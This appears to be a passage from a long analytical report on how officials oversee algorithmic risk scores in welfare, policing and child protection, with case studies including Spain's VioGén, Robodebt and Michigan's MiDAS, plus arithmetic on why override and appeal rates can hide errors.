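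This workaround may get the man his course, but nobody can review a reason that the caseworker never wrote down, and a colleague could use the same method to keep someone off a course out of dislike. The false answer also stays in the records, where a statistician may later use it to revise the formula. The ministry sees a low rate of correction and may take it as a sign that caseworkers are satisfied.

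Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that officials' reluctance to openly correct profiles depends on context, including policy and how an office is organised. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) expands this into four groups of factors, covering policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on individuals' mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. If she is right, a caseworker who reviews profiles carefully in one office could approve them without scrutiny in another.

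### Spain's domestic violence score

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has suffered domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions on topics such as weapons, threats and the man's jealousy. The software turns the answers into a risk level. Women at the highest level can get round-the-clock protection, while those at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. Before a redesign in 2025, the system had five levels, from negligible to extreme, and officers could raise the level the software assigned but not lower it.

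The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials estimate police accept the algorithm's risk level about 95% of the time. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner after an assessment. The ministry would not disclose their risk levels, but the newspaper found the levels for 98 women in a judicial agency's reports, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk.

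The score seems to have distinguished between levels of risk to some extent, even though 56% of the 98 women killed were at the two lowest levels, where police offer the least protection. Those levels held about 83% of active cases in 2024. If that share was the same in earlier years, a woman at one of the higher levels was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman at one of the two lowest. Police protection may have prevented other killings at the higher levels, in which case the score distinguished between women even better than this suggests. The ministry also objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, or that a different partner committed them.

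The ministry credits VioGén with reducing violence, and says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Other changes in policing and the law could have contributed to the fall. López-Ossorio and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison and found that 38.7% of 194 women without police protection were attacked again, compared with 13.6% of women who had it. But police had closed those 194 cases and then reopened them after a new complaint, which probably makes the 38.7% too high.

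After the police have accepted a score, other officials can come to rely on it too. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk level and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to be a separate check on the police assessment, but used its result as evidence. Her family later won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

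In 2022, police near Madrid accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid after an interview she had wanted to end because she was tired. Her neighbours told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. When her husband ignored a restraining order, her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment. Those who dealt with the case later had only the score, which was based on an incomplete interview.

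Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. With the help of a specialist lawyer, she got her level raised to extreme and received constant protection. The lawyer helped by improving the information that went into the score. An officer who reviewed only the finished score would have had little reason to change it. Police unions say some officers handle the cases of more than 100 victims, which leaves little time to learn more about each one.

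Spain redesigned its domestic violence system after questions about the system's effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). According to Spain's Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025), the redesign added risk indicators, recalibrated the formula, connected more databases and abolished the negligible risk level. A new protocol also requires specific protection measures for each level. This guarantees women a minimum of help, but it also makes assigning the right level more important.

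The share of women at the bottom of the scale has hardly changed since the redesign. Before it, 83% of cases were at the two lowest levels. *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports that 89,016 of 106,549 active cases were at low risk at the end of August 2026. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) puts the figure at 89,541 of 106,992, or 84%, by the end of October. The sorting may still have improved, since different women may now be at the low level. Elia also reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by 23 November. Thirteen had previously reported abuse, and eight had restraining orders in force. The police had probably never had a score to accept or reject for most of the women who had not reported abuse.

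### What experiments find

Unlike a 95% acceptance rate, an experiment can show whether officers would have reached the same conclusions without the software, because researchers control who sees the advice and what it recommends.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They compared how closely people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, and found no sign that people gave the algorithm more weight. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination. Martínez Cristóbal cites this study when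 he describes automation bias, but its results are evidence against the idea that officials defer to advice simply because it comes from software.

People can follow an algorithm too much even when they follow it no more than they would an expert. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human reviewers prevent discrimination by algorithms. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their review did not prevent the discriminatory one from affecting decisions. Those who used the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had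 an effect. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

These were professionals doing familiar tasks, though they worked in the private sector and the consequences were invented. They may also have had little chance to detect the problem. A system that ranks women slightly too low can give a plausible recommendation in every case, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many cases. Even a conscientious reviewer can't do that when seeing one file at a time.

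Scores can also change decisions by drawing attention to the thing they measure. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding on pretrial release or government home improvement loans. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions but also led them to give risk more weight in their decisions, which could widen racial disparities. A judge is supposed to balance the risk of releasing a defendant against the defendant's liberty. If the screen shows a number only for risk, that balance can shift even when the number is accurate. The participants were not officials, so the size of the effect may differ in court.

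In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) points out that this research usually focuses on the person using the system and pays less attention to whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. For example, a judge could use a score flawlessly by the standards of these experiments without ever telling the defendant about it.

Arni and Körtner ran their experiment in real job centres in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. The software predicted how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could give more support to those at risk of a long spell. It made a prediction for everyone but showed it to caseworkers in only half of cases, chosen at random. The main sample covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers between October 2013 and February 2014.

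The predictions were poor. In tests on the training data, each version of the model had been off by an average of between 58 and 93 days. In the field, the predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. In Arni and Körtner's framework, a caseworker who starts with an estimate b and sees a prediction p arrives at λb + (1 − λ)p, where λ is the weight on the caseworker's own view. If she expected 100 days, saw a prediction of 200 and set λ at 0.75, she would then expect 125. Ideally, λ reflects how reliable each source is, so it should have been close to 1 here, but the caseworkers did not know how reliable the software was.

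Caseworkers who saw the software's predictions changed their own estimates only a little, but they acted differently, and not in the way the canton wanted. When the software predicted a spell of 90 days or less, they were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, so the extra attention went to the people who seemed to need it least. These people then left unemployment faster, with no change in their later wages.

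Arni and Körtner argue that the prediction gave supervisors a benchmark, so caseworkers put extra effort into cases where failure would be hardest to excuse. If the software predicts 60 days and the person is still out of work after 120, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong. The supervisor would not ask if the prediction had been 300 days. Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not hold more meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases that make their results look good. The benchmark explanation fits the results, but it comes from a model, and the researchers did not observe supervisors blaming anyone.

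This experiment also shows that looking only at overrides can miss a prediction's influence. The software did not recommend any action, so caseworkers had nothing to override, but a poor prediction still changed who got help.

### When officials depart from the score

Officials do not always follow a score, even when the law requires them to consider it. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studies the effect using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The extra releases also led to somewhat more missed court dates and crime before trial.

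Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found something similar in Virginia, where judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. The score affected sentences at first, but judges appeared to use it less over time, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Judges systematically gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores implied. This was a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, because young people reoffend more often. But many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, and a risk score does not measure blame. Some of these departures may have served the purpose of sentencing better than following the score would have.

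The blame calculation helps explain why judges drifted back while Spanish police rarely departed from the score. A judge has no manager who counts overrides, so V and k are small. The judge also faces visible criticism if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but hardly any for detaining someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release offers some protection, as Albright found, though perhaps not enough to outweigh the risk of criticism for long. The calculation therefore predicts that officials will follow harsh recommendations more reliably than lenient ones. Comparing Kentucky with Spain doesn't test this directly, because the two systems differ in too many other ways.

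The strongest evidence for selective reliance comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. It mainly predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again.

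For a time, a technical fault gave the software some wrong inputs, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Staff had changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

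This finding is unusually valuable because the errors arose by accident in real work. It shows that experienced staff can notice a bad score without being told that the software is faulty, and that needing approval does not always stop them from acting. These staff were well placed to notice because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's records themselves. A Spanish judge who receives only a risk level, or a benefit official with six minutes per file, has much less basis for questioning a score.

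The study's finding is also narrower than its title may suggest. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the software would have produced with correct inputs. Staff therefore caught cases where the software did not do what its designers intended. Comparing displayed scores with recalculated ones cannot show whether staff would also catch a fault in the design, such as a target variable that puts one group at a disadvantage.

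In later research on the same county, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20%, and staff reduced it to 9%. This shows that staff used their own judgment, but it does not prove that their individual decisions were better, since real differences in danger could account for part of the gap. Arni and Körtner also list studies in which predictions improved the results of human decisions, including one in child protection.

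### What an override rate can show

Agencies often cite the override rate as evidence that officials supervise a score. The rate also limits how many errors those officials can have corrected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Correcting half of the errors requires at least 50 overrides, a rate of 5%. At a rate of 1%, officials made only ten overrides, so at least 90 errors remain.

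Within that limit, the same rate is compatible with very different results.

| How the reviewer chooses 50 cases to override | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks only wrong recommendations | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Picks at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Picks only correct recommendations | 0 | 50 | 150 |

More generally, if a share e of recommendations is wrong and officials override a smaller share r, the final share of wrong decisions lies between e − r and e + r. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officials override 1%, between 9% and 11% of decisions will be wrong, so human review cannot remove most of the errors. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, though, officials with the same override rate could be catching every error. The record of overrides does not show which is the case, so the agency also has to find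 out how many recommendations are wrong.

The override rate can therefore stay at 5% while supervision collapses. Suppose a benefit office's officials start out like the reviewer in the first row of the table. Then their workload doubles, and managers begin to treat 5% as the normal override rate. Officials who no longer have time to read the files meet that rate by picking decisions to override almost at random. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 140, but the monthly report looks the same. This is a stable-metric failure because the override rate is supposed to show that people are checking the software.

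The acceptance rate is even harder to interpret when a score expresses a probability. If 14% of women rated low risk are harmed again, the rating was not necessarily wrong for each of them, because low risk does not mean no risk. Officers can improve on the rating only if they have information that distinguishes the women in greater danger. Suppose VioGén rates 1,000 women as low risk, 140 of them will be harmed again, and officers raise the level for 50. If officers chose at random, they would raise the level for about seven of the 140. With perfect foresight, they would raise it for 50 of the 140 and leave 90 at the low level. The national acceptance rate of 95% is compatible with either outcome. Because officers could not lower a level, the rate also does not show how often they thought the software had overestimated the danger.

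In Polish job centres, some of the disagreement with the score was never counted. The arithmetic applies only to what open overrides can achieve. When officials choose the answers that determine the score, their judgement may already have affected it, for better or worse. VioGén also depends on such judgements. An officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated or an assault was severe, and two officers could answer differently after the same interview.

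### Who takes the blame for a wrong score

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way an official can take the blame after a disaster. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. Accounts of the crash concentrated on their errors, although automation had taken away much of the experience they needed.

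Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The New York Times, sees the same pattern with VioGén: people credit the system when it succeeds and blame a human for not monitoring it properly when it fails. Green (2022) makes a similar argument about institutions. Policies requiring human oversight let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause, because the agency can point to the official who had the power to overrule the algorithm.

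Following the score can protect officials on most days and still expose them to blame after a scandal. On an ordinary day, nobody investigates a decision that agreed with the software, but an official who overrides it may have to explain why to a manager. After a death or a scandal, investigators look for someone who could have prevented it, and find the official who accepted the score. The risk of that blame gives officials less reason to follow scores, but scandals are rare, so ordinary days probably have more influence on what they do. The official in the blame calculation would start overriding more often only if F became large when averaged over all wrong scores, including those nobody investigates.

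Sometimes the state has to answer instead of the individual official, as in the Escarraman case. This is one response to Bovens's problem of many hands. Disciplining one officer would have achieved less. Although an officer can describe the interview and explain why she accepted the result, she cannot explain why the formula weighted the answers as it did, because the ministry has kept the weights secret. She also has no power to change them for the next woman.

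## What happens when people cannot question the decision

Appeals and complaints give an agency facts that are missing from its files, such as the cleaner's explanation that she had misread the form. If the claimant wins, the agency corrects one decision. It can also learn where its score goes wrong, but only if someone collects the rulings and acts on them.

### How few errors come back

Suppose the benefit office wrongly records fraud against 100 people. Its letters reach 80 of them in time to appeal. Half of those 80 can't tell what they have supposedly done, because the letter gives no reasons and doesn't mention a score. Of the 40 who can, half no longer have the payslips they need. Of the remaining 20, half decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Ten people appeal and eight win, so the office learns of eight of its 100 mistakes.

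The losses multiply, so a better tribunal would hardly help. The office would learn of ten errors instead of eight if the tribunal never made a mistake, but it would learn of 16 if every letter that arrived gave clear reasons.

Agencies sometimes present a low number of lost appeals as proof of quality. Compare two offices:

| | Office with clear letters | Office with unclear letters |
|---|---|---|
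| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 100 |
| Decisions overturned on appeal | 8 | 8 |
| Published overturn rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The overturn rate could stay at 0.8% for years while an office moved from the first column to the second. A low rate may well mean the decisions are good, but the office can't know without examining decisions that nobody appealed.

Moving the burden of proof to the citizen distorts the figures in another way. Suppose an agency flags 100 people, 40 of whom it really did overpay. If the agency has to prove each overpayment, it succeeds for 30 people, a hit rate of 30%. If the flagged people must instead prove that they were not overpaid, the 40 can't, and neither can 30 of the other 60, who have lost their papers. The records now show 70 overpayments, a hit rate of 70%. The score hasn't changed, but it looks more than twice as good, and 30 of the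 70 findings are wrong. If the agency retrains the score on these findings, the new version will partly predict who doesn't keep their papers.

Many agencies also collect disputed debts before anyone has reviewed them. This takes money from people who may need it to challenge the debt, and the agency can report the sum as recovered while the dispute is still open.

All of this happened, in different combinations, in three well-documented cases. Only the Dutch tax authority used a predictive score. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules, so they had no AUC or calibration to monitor. Their figures that looked healthy were debts raised and money collected.

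### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the account later. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for risk, and an official checked the riskiest ones by hand. The model treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, 2026). According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official was not told why a score was high, and so could not have told a parent.

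The score helped determine whom the authority checked, but much of the harm came afterwards, from a rigid repayment rule. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Some parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's mistaken view that the law required full repayment, so appeals corrected little. The authority could also treat each appeal it won as evidence that it was right.

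The authority's financial figures could not show the problem either. Amnesty reports that the authority's fraud operations had to recover at least as much as they cost, and a wrongful repayment counted towards that aim as much as a justified one.

People outside the authority exposed the error by looking at many cases together. A lawyer represented parents who had all used the same childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of those families in 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for files. Pi and colleagues record that an audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019, and that a parliamentary inquiry led to the government's resignation in 2021. By 2025 the Netherlands had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still processing compensation.

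It is unclear how much of the harm came from the score. Many families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency, regardless of what the model predicted. Even with a perfectly accurate score, the authority's repayment rule would still have ruined parents over small gaps in their paperwork.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's income from tax records and spreading it evenly over the period under review. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, anyone whose averaged income differed from what they had reported had to explain the difference, and those who failed to do so owed a debt.

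Suppose a shop worker earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 each fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. The tax record and her report are both correct, so a check of data quality would find no errors.

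To clear herself, she would have to show when she had earned the money. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients needing payslips and bank statements from years earlier. In the meantime, the government could take the alleged debt from her benefits, tax refund or bank account. It also used private debt collectors (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*).

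Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 (88%) of them. The budget package that included the scheme had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. The programme would have looked roughly on course to anyone who watched only debts and repayments, even though a person may repay a debt because she can't disprove it or because the agency has already taken the money.

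Unlike many of the Dutch parents, Australians who appealed could win. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the method was unlawful. According to the minister's account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, there were at least 424 tribunal cases about income averaging.

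The government lost these cases but did not change the rule. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department did not appeal Carney's decisions. An appeal would have taken the dispute to the tribunal's second tier and made it public. By accepting individual losses, the department kept the reasoning from the public and continued to average everyone else's income. Even 424 lost cases would be only about one for every thousand people affected, so an official who treated lost appeals as the error rate could have concluded that the scheme was 99.9% accurate.

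The manager of the appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the key 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Nobody needed to read them all, but the branch lacked a way to pick out the rulings that challenged the whole scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended creating one, and also recommended that the agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.

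A test case in the Federal Court stopped the method. On 27 November 2019, the government conceded that it had not validly raised a debt against a woman named Amato. It began refunds in July 2020, and in 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million. He thought ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw, but he found little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation.

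The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance. The larger sum suggests how much the earlier settlement had depended on which files the government had handed over.

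About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). People from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without giving further evidence. Those who were pursued but never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead seek a larger sum through an individual assessment, and Beach expects the last of those payments by July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government plans a law to stop the payments from counting as income, because counting them could reduce the recipients' benefits.

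SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it may be money the government was never entitled to claim.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what employers and claimants had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that former claimants had no reason to check. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software could record fraud without an official reviewing the case. In some cases it also spread wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year.

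The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency's income from penalties reportedly rose from about $3 million to about $69 million in little more than a year. The software treated people who did not respond as guilty, so undelivered letters increased the amount of fraud it found.

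Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that year. It later reviewed 40,195 cases that the software had decided alone and found 85% of the fraud findings wrong. Among 22,589 cases in which staff had taken some part, 44% were wrong, which is lower but still disastrous. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so their involvement may not explain the difference.

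In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages when their right to due process was violated. A court approved a $20 million settlement in early 2024, when some claimants had been waiting for about a decade.

### How institutions answer a challenge

In all three cases the agency received warnings for years before it changed course. Pi and colleagues collected 43 such disputes, in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The cases come from an incident database, earlier research and the press, and involve companies as well as public bodies. Using Bovens's account of accountability, they treat the people who object as a forum that demands an explanation, and examine how the institution responds.

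The study identifies six kinds of institutional response: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may complain and where, defending the algorithm, keeping it secret, and making small concessions or delaying. By its own coding, the two most common were defending the algorithm, in 20 of the 43 cases, and secrecy, in 16, and the Dutch tax authority did both.

A stable metric is especially useful for defending an algorithm because the agency can answer one person's complaint with an average. In Arkansas, officials defended software that allocated home care to disabled people as "much more objective" than human assessors. The software sharply cut care for nearly half of recipients in 2016, and officials pointed out that others had received more hours. That was true, but it did not help someone who could no longer get enough care or explain why the software had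 cut her hours.

Idaho's health department claimed that the formula behind its budgets for disabled people was a trade secret. The people affected could not show that the formula was inaccurate without seeing it, so they argued that the state had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. Teachers in Houston used a similar argument against software that graded their performance. Pi and colleagues recommend this approach to others. It has an advantage where accuracy figures look good, because a court can decide that someone received no reasons without first deciding whether the score was right.

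The Idaho dispute continued after the plaintiffs won. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the tool and improve appeals, but in March 2025 a court held the department in contempt for its delays and appointed a special master to supervise it. The work was still unfinished in 2026, 14 years after the case began.

By contrast, England abandoned its exam-grading model within days. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick resolutions to immediate harm, a clear link to one institution's decision and an alternative that is easy to adopt. Students all received their grades on the same morning, and the teachers' grades were ready to use. Robodebt letters arrived at one address at a time, and recipients had no easy way to find out how many others had received one. The study also finds that strength in one respect can't make up for weakness in another. A well-organised campaign achieves little if no court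 or regulator can enforce the result, and a better tribunal hardly helps people who never received a letter.

The study can't show how agencies usually behave, because the researchers relied on public sources and searched the database for words such as "lawsuit" and "protest". An agency that corrected its score after a few private complaints would probably not appear. So the counts describe what institutions do once a dispute has become public, when they have the most reason to be defensive.

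### The Chancellor Trap

In each of these disputes, someone with formal power could have stopped the system much earlier. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) offers an explanation of why such people fail to act. Niu distinguishes the right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, which depends on handling information. A minister or official may keep the right to decide while others choose which files arrive, draft the decision and define success. Checking their work takes longer than signing it, so approval becomes a habit, as it can for officials who defer to a score.

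Niu takes the model from imperial China, where emperors had final authority but could not read everything. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and punished the officials who contradicted him, after which nobody corrected him. Under the Tang, messengers who carried urgent military papers gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu uses the Ming to show that whoever drafts a text sets the default, which takes effort to change. Niu argues that software which ranks documents, summarises evidence and drafts recommendations can now occupy the same position, without anyone intending to seize power.

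Robodebt supports part of this argument. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might be unlawful. In February 2015, a minute to ministers noted that the plan might need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the way the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet had the authority to refuse the scheme, but the proposal left out the main reason to do so.

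However, people wrote that paper, and they could have done so without software. The minister who took the proposal forward had also signed the earlier minute containing the warning, so he did not depend entirely on his files. The example shows that control over drafts can weaken formal authority, but not that software makes the problem worse, which is the newer part of Niu's claim.

### Do capable states simply fail less?

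Niu looks for evidence by comparing ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. A country counts as having a visible failure in a given year if the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, recorded any incident there. The main explanatory variable is the country's score the year before on the United Nations' index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. The statistical model compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries can't produce the result.

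When a country's index rose by 0.1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there was about ten percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the estimate is very uncertain, and a conventional 95% range runs from about 21 points lower to one point higher. The result is statistically significant at the usual threshold in a second version of the model, but that version uses only six countries because it has to drop those that had an incident in every year or in none. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less independent information than their number suggests.

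Even a precise estimate would not show whether capable states hide their failures or have fewer of them. Suppose a country averages four serious failures a year, occurring at random, and each has a 25% chance of becoming public.

| | Failures a year | Chance that each becomes public | Chance of at least one public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 25% | 63% |
| After halving failures | 2 | 25% | 39% |
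| After halving publicity | 4 | 12.5% | 39% |

The panel records only the last column, so it can't distinguish the safer country from the quieter one. Niu acknowledges this and calls it observational equivalence.

Niu still leans towards the darker reading, that digital states are better at hiding failures, partly because the index did not predict the number of incidents per inhabitant. But this result does not clearly favour either reading, since one might expect both real safety and better hiding to reduce the number of recorded incidents as well as the number of years with any. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect.

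Another problem is that the database includes incidents in which the government had no part, such as a company's chatbot giving bad advice. Better online tax forms are unlikely to reduce news coverage of those incidents. If the association is real, something other than government secrecy must explain at least some of it.

Niu also cites the Dutch and Australian scandals as long periods of quiet in highly digital states. They are good evidence that a capable state can do great harm while its figures look healthy. They are not evidence that capable states fail as often as others, because Niu chose them for having failed. A poorly organised state might make more mistakes and never hold the inquiry that would reveal them.

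Robodebt's failure was also visible to the public. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question the government and pass judgement, but the scheme as a whole faced no consequences because each ruling bound the government in only one case. England is just as digital as Australia, yet it dropped its grading model almost at once. Digital administration may delay the discovery of some failures, but these cases suggest that it matters at least as much whether the people affected can find each other, and whether anyone can make the agency stop.

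An agency can find out whether a lack of successful appeals means its decisions were right by reopening those decisions. When Michigan did this, it found that most of the fraud findings it had let stand for years were wrong.

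## Measurements that would reveal the loss

Michigan's agency learned its error rate by reviewing old cases. Most agencies instead monitor figures they can compute immediately, without waiting for true outcomes, which may take months. These figures include the average score, the mix of applicants and the share of cases above the threshold. They can show that the applicants have changed, but not that the score has stopped working for the same kind of applicants.

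### What monitoring without outcomes cannot see

Two papers from April 2026 demonstrate this limit with simulated failures. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used 590,540 online purchases made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five more 30-day periods. A proxy score between 0 and 1 combined the age and completeness of the known outcomes with three indicators that need no outcomes: shifts in the inputs, shifts in the predictions and the model's uncertainty. A second score measured the model's reliability using actual outcomes. The table gives both scores in the last period, after different changes to the data.

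| Simulated change | Proxy score | Score based on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise added to the inputs | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise added to the inputs, and some outcomes changed | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Outcomes changed, inputs untouched | 0.294 | 0.008 |

For the last row, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until only 0.2% of purchases counted as fraud. The model's performance collapsed, but the proxy score was exactly the same as it was without the relabelling. In both cases, the score started at 0.751 and fell as the known outcomes grew older and scarcer.

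The companion paper, Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), repeats the test on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. When only the outcomes changed, none of the four indicators moved at all in any year. But borrowers and lending standards changed so much after 2008 that all four alarms went off every year from 2012, even without any simulated failure. The combined alarm was then at its maximum and could not register a further problem.

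Neither dataset comes from a public agency, but the limit doesn't depend on the data. The model computes its predictions from the inputs, so the inputs determine any indicator built from inputs and predictions. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the indicator, whatever happens to the outcomes. The zeros were therefore certain in advance and aren't evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. Complaints and override rates contain other information and might have changed. Solozobov lists both as possible indicators but did not test them.

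These monitors also compare current data with an earlier period, so a fault that was there from the first day is part of the baseline. A hospital score that predicted cost instead of need would not set off an alarm as long as patients and spending stayed the same.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that someone could detect by installing a monitor. The benefit office that doubled its officials' daily quota, for example, could have seen the harm by matching records it already had. But if fraud doubles among the lowest-scored claims and nobody opens those files, no analysis of the existing records will find it, so the office has to collect new information.

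### Opening cases at random

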